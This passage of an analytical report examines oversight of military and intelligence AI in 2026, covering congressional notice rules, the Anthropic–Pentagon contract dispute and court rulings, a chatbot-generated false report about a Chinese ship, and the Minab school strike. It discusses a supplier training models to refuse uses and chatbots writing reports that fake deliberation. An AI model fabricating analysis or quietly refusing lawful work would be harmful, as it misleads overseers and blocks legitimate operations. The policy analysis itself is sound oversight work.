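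Both deadlines run from the date of the operation, however, and an autonomous tool can wait a long time before acting. If the tool authorised on 2 January does nothing until 20 February, the notice is due on 22 February, 51 days after a person last made a decision about it. The full 88 days could still pass if the military rates every risk as low and does not class the tool as a weapon. Section 395 does not apply in an acknowledged war, such as the one with Iran. The department that runs the operation also rates its risks, and the committees would have to ask for the assessments to learn whether the ratings were honest.

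Because of the split between the two titles, the same tool can come before the intelligence committees when the CIA uses it and the defence committees when Cyber Command does, so neither group sees its whole record. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in August 2026 that "siloes" between the two kinds of special access programme impede its oversight of space. It keeps an annual joint briefing from the spy satellite agency and the Space Force, at which the committee must have access to all the relevant compartmented information. A similar joint briefing on AI would improve oversight with little effort.

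### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems. The rule would cover systems that can begin cyber operations without real-time human approval and might affect civilian infrastructure. The government would tell the committee the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. It would also confirm that it had assessed whether the harm was proportionate, recorded who deployed the system and identified the responsible commander. For the tool authorised on 2 January, the notice would be due on 5 January.

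A written notice is easy to fake, so the committee could question the reviewers in closed session. Officials would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions about what they read and which factors they weighed. This is a plausible guess, but Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of it among committees that handle secrets.

Malik and colleagues model their protection for live operations on Canada's law. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) can review any national security activity unless it is an ongoing operation and the minister decides that a review would damage national security. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can begin its review once the operation ends or the danger passes. Malik and colleagues would also require immediate notice to the committee, so that it has a record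 of the deployment while it waits.

Canada's law also contains a second veto, which they do not discuss. Section 16 lets a minister withhold "special operational information", which includes plans for military operations in a conflict, if sharing it would damage national security. A country that copied only the first veto would have a fairly open system, but if it copied both, a minister might be able to withhold the notice itself.

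Governments will object that the notice could leak. Malik and colleagues answer that it only confirms that a review took place, but their specification also requires it to identify the target scope, which an enemy would most want to know. A better answer is that the American committees already receive notice of covert action, which can be just as sensitive. The notice could also name a type of target, such as port logistics in a given country, without identifying the exact network.

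The objection that notice would cause delay is weaker, because the government could act at once without permission. The notice may even come too late to help. Software can do damage in minutes, so a committee told on the third day could ask how to prevent another attack but could not stop the first. Some governments would also fear discouraging defensive AI, so the proposal exempts defensive tools. That exemption could be abused, since a tool that enters a foreign network to disable an attacker's servers is easy to describe as defence.

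The most serious problem is that an executive may avoid triggering the duty. In the paper's first version of the rule, the duty begins once the government has itself established who is responsible, so a government could avoid it by never reaching that conclusion. Malik and colleagues recognise this and would tie the duty to authorisation instead. Officials could still avoid it, perhaps by having someone approve attacks in batches of a thousand so that the system no longer counted as autonomous, or by issuing one broad authorisation to cover years of deployments.

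A minister's deferral could also last indefinitely, because an operation that leaves an AI agent in a foreign network may remain "ongoing" with no set end. To limit this, the deferral could lapse after 90 days unless the minister gave fresh reasons, and a change of the agent's model could count as a new authorisation.

The legal argument for the proposal is much stronger than the historical one, because the case studies do little to show that such a notice would have changed anything. Malik and colleagues look at Stuxnet, the attack on Iranian nuclear equipment discovered in 2010; NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017 that did an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. No independent committee could have restrained the Russian or Chinese government. In the American case, Stuxnet, they write that no committee received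 a briefing beforehand, but a secret notice to eight leaders might have left no public trace.

### What Congress did in 2025 and 2026

The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, created an AI Futures Steering Committee inside the Pentagon. The committee is to propose policy for systems more advanced than any that now exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", according to bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025). Its report to Congress's defence committees is due by the end of January 2027. The members are Pentagon officials, so Congress will receive the department's own view of how it should handle its systems. LawAI, a legal research institute, also lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the act's notable provisions.

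The intelligence act for fiscal year 2026 requires each agency to track how well its AI performs. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the House and Senate committees say agencies should record where training data came from, test systems in real-world conditions, and decide in advance when to retrain or retire a model. An auditor could use all of this, but most of the detail is in the statement, which carries less legal weight than the act.

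The same document shows how little even a statute can achieve when an agency ignores it. Congress had ordered the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary to set up a group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. They did not, and the committees found the intelligence agencies "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". The committees then set a new deadline of 30 days.

On 20 May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 3 to approve its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which has eleven sections on AI. The section most useful for oversight would require the director of national intelligence to review every intelligence workflow in which AI informs lethal targeting. Within 180 days, the director would tell the committees which tools the agencies use, how much autonomy each has, and whether a person must check the output before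 anyone else receives it. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. Another section would require labels on AI output used in lethal targeting.

The bill also deals with AI agents, which act on computer systems instead of only giving advice. Other departments could not use the agencies' information in such agents until the director had reviewed the access controls, and the review could take up to a year. The director would also have to consider requiring logs of what agents do and ways to reverse unauthorised actions. A separate incident-tracking process covers only security breaches of AI systems, so it would probably miss a mistaken identification by a model that nobody had hacked.

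A further section would require a report to the committees every 180 days on any "novel" use that an agency was considering for the coming year, so that legislators learn of new uses before they begin. A use is novel if it is missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction recorded there, or is high-impact under executive policy. Sixteen days after the committee approved the bill, President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework that defined high-impact uses for secret systems. Unless a replacement exists, officials would have to borrow the civilian definition. The reporting schedule also leaves a gap, because an agency that thinks of a use in February and starts it in April may not have been "considering" it on any reporting date.

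The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules for military AI in June. Besides the human control and record-keeping duties already described, the draft would create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft mostly follows a Democratic bill from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted, and includes much of another from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

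The draft bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban it from choosing nuclear targets as well. Without that second ban, an officer who decides to launch may be choosing from a list that software drew up. One bill before the U.S. Congress would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition requires a weapon to both select and engage targets, so the "or" in the bill could bring many more systems under the rules. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see progress in the Senate's work but think important gaps remain in protecting civilians.

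A draft from the House Armed Services Committee sought, in separate sections, to deploy AI models rapidly and to update the policy for autonomous systems. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes how relations with the Pentagon were poor by then because of the war with Iran and the dismissal of senior officers. The Pentagon had also fallen out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's models.

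Neither the defence bill nor the intelligence bill was law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defence text on 8 December. The matching House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not settled everything. Negotiators often weaken or drop provisions that a committee approved, so those from May and June indicate what senators wanted but may differ from what Congress enacts.

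### More reports than anyone can read

Many of these provisions would require the executive to report to Congress more often. Seven of the eleven AI sections in the Senate's intelligence bill would produce at least one new report or briefing, although another part of the bill repeals old reporting duties that the committee thinks unnecessary. The Pentagon alone must now send Congress about 1,400 reports, up from about 500. If all of them fell due in one year, spending one day on each would take nearly six full-time staff.

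Political scientists have an explanation for why so few people do this work. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators prefer "fire alarms" to "police patrols", meaning that they would rather wait for someone to complain than search for problems, because searching takes a lot of work and wins few votes. This works tolerably well in most policy areas. But people whom a secret AI model wrongly flags do not know that it happened, so few complain. Malik and colleagues hope their 72-hour notice would serve as an alarm by giving the committee a dated event to respond to, but they leave open whether busy legislators would respond.

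Some officials cope with the volume of reports by writing them with the GenAI.mil chatbots, as Hale reported. This may do no harm in a routine account of spending on spare parts, and it could free staff for better work. The risk is greater when Congress asks a question to make the department think about the answer. A chatbot can produce ten fluent pages on the risks of a targeting system even if nobody in the department has considered them, and a committee cannot easily tell from the text. If the committee's overworked staff then use AI to summarise the report, the exchange may involve almost no human judgement.

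AI drafting also strengthens the argument for questioning people in person. Fabricating a written notice already took little effort and now takes almost none, but an official still has to answer follow-up questions personally. Congress could require a named official to vouch for each report and be ready to testify about it. It could ask for the same labels on AI-written reports that the Senate wants on AI-assisted targeting. Staff could choose 20 factual statements at random from a report and ask for the evidence behind each. If 5% of the report's statements are wrong, they would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one.

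Those checks need people who can recognise a bad answer, and Congress has few of them. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science. The Government Accountability Office has since taken over some of that work. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants leading AI researchers to get faster clearances or one-time access to secrets so that the government can warn them about foreign spies. The committee could use the same procedure to get advice from researchers. For example, a researcher with one day's access to a targeting system's test results could tell members which questions to ask.

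## What the companies that supply the models can see and refuse

An outside researcher can tell a committee what to ask about AI models in general, but the company that trained a particular model usually knows its weaknesses best. Its engineers have watched the model fail in tests and heard complaints from other customers. The company can also write limits on use into its contract, so it is one of the few parties outside government that can refuse an intelligence agency's requests. But it is unelected and profits from the sale, so it has a reason to play down faults and accept uses it has doubts about.

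### How much a supplier sees

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made some of these arrangements public. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down once such a model is running. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

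The limits in Anthropic's contract therefore depended on the customer's honesty. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for a banned purpose, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak, a partner company or the Pentagon.

A supplier has much more influence over its next model than over one already deployed. Anthropic replaces deployed Claude models with newly trained ones instead of patching them, and the training affects what the new models will refuse to do. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each version before use, without Anthropic's supervision, but they could miss a flaw or a bias.

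### The dispute over two limits

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

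Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also said AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy some location data, and a model could use it to profile millions of people, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, this was the weakest part of Anthropic's position, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports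 in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the California court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

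President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

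Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The law also required the department to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none discussed any milder measures.

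### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. The older one, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the California court ruled that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

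The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second law, from 2018, and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority read the 2018 law as covering manipulation by anyone, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training. It said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

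Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude despite the California ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided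 with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model, but it can influence the next one. So can every supplier that trains its own models, and a company that keeps its objections to itself would be harder to catch than one that states them in a contract. The Pentagon's best reply is that Anthropic had named the uses it opposed, so it had a particular motive to train a future model to refuse them. That would justify testing new versions for such refusals or buying from another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

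### What other suppliers accepted

Much less is known about what other suppliers agreed to. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon AI contract, so companies that have since joined the classified networks presumably accepted them. He told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force. That principle is looser than Anthropic's limit, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" reportedly included in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won business his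 company had lost, so his criticism alone is not sufficient evidence. An auditor would need to know whether OpenAI's terms forbid anything that the law allows, and who checks that they are followed.

### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 applied much of the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. They must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

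The ban on secret changes helps auditors, but the clause could also apply to a model that refuses a request, since a refusal arguably prevents use. The memorandum does not settle whether it does. If agencies read the clause that way, they could require suppliers to train models not to refuse requests, including requests to help with unlawful surveillance.

Under another clause, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work done as a subcontractor. The White House did not define such a pattern or provide for a hearing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) treats the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.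 Read literally, the clause also covers a company that repeatedly helps with unlawful surveillance, which the same policies forbid. But the agency that ordered the surveillance might also be the one that has to end the contract.

On 20 November 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, as Crowell & Moring explain. Contractors must also withhold communications that the government considers privileged. A committee that doubts the Pentagon's account of a model could still ask the company that made it, but the government would know about the request and could restrict the answer.

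### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that only the elected government should decide which lawful uses to pursue. They say that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that a supplier with different politics might forbid uses that most people support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful military uses. But in secret work, "all lawful uses" often means all uses that the executive branch's own lawyers approve.

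The case for letting suppliers refuse rests on their knowledge of how their models fail and on the ordinary freedom to decide what to sell. Amodei said Anthropic's limits came from that knowledge, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. However, the argument from knowledge supports the limit on autonomous warfare better than the one on surveillance. A model may be capable of sorting Americans' records, in which case the objection is about rights, and an AI company has no special authority on those. A supplier's limit also disappears if the agency switches to a company that doesn't insist on it.

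In the Nguyen and Horowitz assessments, Vinh Nguyen argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress. A statute would apply to every supplier and not depend on one company's willingness to lose money. But Congress is slow, and Michael Horowitz mentions concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

The legislature has the best claim to decide. Until it does, suppliers should be free to refuse a sale or agree limits in advance, but not to approve individual operations. Somebody must also be able to check whether the agency is keeping to a limit, however well written, and a supplier that cannot see the prompts is badly placed to do this.

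### Contract terms that help an overseer

A contract can make a system easier to inspect without giving the supplier any say over its use. The table lists five useful terms.

| Term | What an overseer gains | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs kept for auditors | Evidence of how staff really use the model | Storage, and a valuable target for spies | Some use goes unrecorded, or nobody reads the log |
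| Notice of model changes | A chance to retest | Delay | The notice covers the model but not the software around it |
| Access for cleared evaluators | Independent test results | Clearances, and a risk to the supplier's trade secrets | The right binds the main contractor but not the model's maker |
| Incident reports | News of faults found elsewhere | Staff time, and legal risk for the supplier | The supplier or the agency hides its own mistakes |
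| Ability to switch supplier | A realistic way to stop using a bad model | Maintaining and testing a second model | The agency switches to escape a limit |

Storing text logs is cheap. If 2 million people each made 20 requests a day, and each request and its answer took up 5 kilobytes, the log would grow by 200 gigabytes a day, or about 73 terabytes a year. A few large hard drives would hold that, though images and video would need far more space. Security is a bigger concern than expense, because a foreign spy who obtained the log could see what every analyst was working on. The agency should therefore keep the log on its own classified network, where auditors can read it but the supplier cannot. Auditors could use risk scores like Claude Gov's, alongside a random sample, to choose which prompts to read.

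Notice of a new model is useful only if it leaves time for testing. If testing takes 30 days and a new version arrives every 60, an agency that waits for the results will use each version for only 30 days before the next one arrives. The contract could let staff use an untested version for routine paperwork while keeping the old one for high-risk work. It should also require the contractor that builds the surrounding software to give notice of changes, since a new setting or filter can alter the system's output even if the model is the same.

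The Pentagon often gets Claude through other companies, so a right to inspect may cover only the main contractor. The agency should require that contractor to include the same right in its contract with the model's maker. Evaluators could then join the testing that the Pentagon and cloud companies already do. Suppliers will worry that an evaluator might later work for a competitor, and a confidentiality agreement only partly addresses this concern.

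Incident reports must come from both the supplier and the agency. The supplier may learn from another customer that a model invents sources in a particular language, but only the agency can see whether this happened in a classified report. Both have reasons to keep quiet, and the Anthropic dispute may have given suppliers another, because Michael cited the company's question about an operation as evidence of risk in his memo. A contract could name an overseer who can take such questions from the supplier, and state that asking them is not grounds for ending the contract.

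An agency that can switch suppliers cannot tell an overseer that it has no alternative to a faulty model. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests how hard switching is without a replacement ready. Keeping a second model available would shorten the switch, but the agency would have to test both, and models trained on similar data may share weaknesses. The contract should let auditors keep the old model and its logs after the switch, so that the agency cannot get rid of evidence of a mistake by changing supplier.

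## Handling failures, complaints and disclosures from inside

Old logs matter most when a system has failed and officials disagree about why. Two American failures in the war with Iran became public in 2026, and most of what outsiders know about each comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, as Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The familiar format seems to have helped the report pass as ordinary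 intelligence. Military aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. But Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's original wording, according to which officials examined a report that a special operations analyst had written. Apparently the analyst made the error and other people found it just before the operation.

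The public learned of all this on 18 September, when Lillis and Cohen published their story for CNN, at least three months after the event. They relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not comment. Within days, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate and to find out whether other serious AI targeting failures had stayed secret, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators cited only public reports. They may have learned of the incident from the press, or already known and been unable to say so.

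The earliest useful check would have been for a second analyst to open the sources behind the claim about the cargo. Reading a manifest would not have settled the matter, because manifests can be false, but the analyst could have asked which intercept or document mentioned nuclear components. If none did, the report should have gone no further. Software could make this check easier by linking each factual claim to its source passage, but someone would still have to read the passage, because chatbots can cite real sources that do not support their claims.

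A label disclosing the use of AI would also have helped. The officials who eventually examined the report discovered that AI had helped write it, so its readers apparently had not known. The 2024 framework's duty to warn readers about analysis based solely on AI output was probably still in force that spring, but an official could argue that it did not apply because a person had chosen the question. The labels that the Senate Intelligence Committee wants for AI used in lethal targeting might not have covered the report either, because the plan was to board the ship, not attack it.

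CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no shared guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

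The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times describes an Amnesty International analysis that found the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the military's preliminary finding, who said Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

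Old data was one problem. According to CNN's sources in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), commanders also ignored alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform that intelligence on possible targets needed rechecking, and did so for "expediency". At least one piece of software therefore seems to have given the right warning.

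AI's part is harder to establish. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, and that Claude does not create targets directly but works with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest. The most specific account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review, and is summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to that account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

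If that account is right, AI passed on an old mistake and gave people less time to notice it. Bloomberg did not report that AI ordered or carried out the attack. A person working from the same record might well have chosen the same building, but might also have found the school's website if they had spent an hour on it. The public evidence does not show which would have happened, because the Pentagon has released neither its findings nor the records behind them.

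Legislators have sometimes gone further than this evidence. In March, more than 120 House Democrats reasonably asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. On 29 October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent President Trump a letter that gave the school and the ship as examples of AI misuse. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes the letter, which said Americans had a right to know if the military had killed schoolchildren "based on the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". The sentence is conditional, but it suggests a cause that no published investigation has found. Bloomberg's sources blamed old records and too much trust in Maven, not a chatbot's advice, though the word "chatbot" is accurate for the ship.

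The letter was mainly about Trump's own reported use of Grok, including a question about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on how the White House keeps records of its AI use and any past incidents. They could not compel the briefing because they belong to the minority party.

### What happened to the school inquiry

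The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command but has not named him. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the general nevertheless submitted his report to Central Command, in April, and that Central Command still had it in July. Only a handful of officers could see what the interviewed service members had said, even though other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from it.

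Leaders also held off on the detailed intelligence review that DIA almost always carries out after a notable strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented. A US official told him that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review, because it had to be free of any agency involved. This reason has some merit, since DIA had reportedly supplied the old data, but it does not explain why Congress had to wait for the findings. By 23 October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published them. Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to hold them until after the November elections, a plan that Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered.

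### A procedure for the next failure

An agency should decide how it will respond to a failure before one happens, because afterwards the people involved will be busy and may have something to hide. The first step after a failure should be to preserve the evidence, ideally within hours. For a chatbot, this means the user's question, the documents the software retrieved, the answer, the model version and the settings. Nobody can reliably recreate this evidence later, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. For a targeting system, it also means the database record as it stood that day, any warnings on it, and how long each person spent before approving the target.

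The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI output as an official record if they rely on it in decisions, but lets each agency judge when that applies, as Wilkinson explains. An analyst who uses a chatbot for rough notes might delete the exchange before anyone knows it mattered. Keeping all exchanges for a year, and longer after an incident, would avoid the problem.

The agency then has to stop or limit the system. Switching off Maven during a war could also lead to deaths, so the first step will often be a narrower restriction. After Minab, Central Command could have blocked any recommendation based on a record that nobody had checked for two years. After the ship incident, the military could have recalled the false report from everyone who received it and required a second reader for any similar report. Someone outside the unit that made the mistake should give the order to resume full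 use.

An overseer should be told of a failure within a fixed time, say 72 hours after anyone in the unit notices it. The first notice can be a paragraph, because a unit that waits for a full explanation may never send one. American law already requires agencies to inform the intelligence committees of any "significant intelligence failure", but it doesn't specify a number of days and leaves the agency to decide what is significant. In Britain, codes of practice give public authorities ten working days to report certain surveillance errors to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner once they have established that an error occurred.

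The duty has to cover near misses. The ship case killed nobody and did almost no harm, but it revealed a dangerous weakness. NASA has collected near-miss reports from US civil aviation since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An analyst who reports a bad AI answer should get similar protection, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal.

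An investigator from outside the unit should send the report to the unit and the inspector general on the same day. The school inquiry had an outside investigator, but the command under investigation received the report and kept it.

Finally, the agency should publish that a failure happened, who answers for it and what has changed. In the ship case, three sentences would have been enough to say that AI misidentified the cargo, that forces prepared to board before officials found the error, and that a named commander now requires a second analyst to check such reports. This would not have revealed any intercepts. Officials might say that even this would harm relations with China. American rules allow classification for that reason but not to prevent embarrassment, so an overseer who has read the file should decide which is the real reason.

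| Step | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Officials traced the error to a chatbot; it is not known whether they kept the full exchange | An investigator interviewed those involved, but few officers could see the answers |
| Stop or limit the system | Officials halted the operation; nothing is known about limits on the chatbot | No known limit on Maven |
| Notify an overseer | Not known; senators cited press reports | Legislators asked repeatedly and had not seen the report by July |
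| Investigate from outside | None announced before the senators' request | Yes, but Central Command received the report |
| Publish | No | Not by late October |

### Complaining without knowing what happened

Officials could investigate these two failures because they had noticed them. They will learn of many other mistakes only if the person harmed complains, and that person may know almost nothing. Suppose a model flags a nurse as a possible courier for a terrorist group because her phone often travels on the same bus as a suspect's. Border officers start searching her luggage on every trip, and nobody tells her why.

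In Britain she could go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies. It charges no fee, and she does not have to prove that anyone watched her, though she must show some reason to think she might be at risk of surveillance. The agencies have to give the tribunal whatever documents it needs, and it can examine them without her. So that the law can be argued in public, the tribunal often assumes her allegations are true and decides whether such conduct would be lawful. It can quash warrants, award compensation and order an agency to destroy records. If she loses, it normally tells her only that it has made no determination in her favour, which could mean nobody watched her or somebody did so lawfully.

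In 2015 the tribunal ruled that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had kept one human rights group's intercepted emails for too long and had not followed its own procedures with another. It then corrected the ruling because it had named the wrong organisation as one of the victims. The tribunal had full access and still confused two complainants, so it could presumably also miss a complainant whom a model had recorded only as a phone number and a score.

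The nurse's complaint could fail in other ways too. The border service's file may record only that "intelligence indicates" a link, with no mention of a model. The tribunal would then have to know to ask for the model's logs, and the agency would have to have kept them. Even if the lead was wrong, the tribunal might find that the agency had acted lawfully if it collected the phone data legally and followed its procedures.

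Britain has a partial remedy for people who don't know that an error has harmed them. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell a person about a serious error that has caused them significant harm, if the Commissioner judges that disclosure is in the public interest. The Commissioner must also tell them about their right to go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. But the duty covers failures to comply with legal requirements, so it would probably not apply to a model that was merely mistaken. Legislators could extend it to serious harm from any false AI lead.

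### Someone to argue the other side

The United States has no equivalent tribunal. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can appoint advisers (*amici curiae*, or "friends of the court") from a list of at least five cleared experts. The court mostly uses them for new or important legal questions, and they can raise privacy concerns or explain the technology to the judges. They do not represent individuals, and someone like the nurse cannot ask for one. An adviser might persuade the court to require error tests for a filtering tool, but would rarely see the lead the tool produced about her.

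Someone who suspects she was secretly surveilled could sue in an ordinary court, but would struggle to show that the surveillance had affected her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not sue because their fear of surveillance was too speculative. People facing criminal charges are better placed, since the government must tell them if its evidence comes from foreign intelligence surveillance. But the Justice Department gave defendants no such notice of Section 702 surveillance during the law's first five years. AI makes this duty easier to avoid. If a model flags someone and an investigator then gathers fresh evidence by ordinary means, officials may decide that none of the evidence "derived from" the surveillance.

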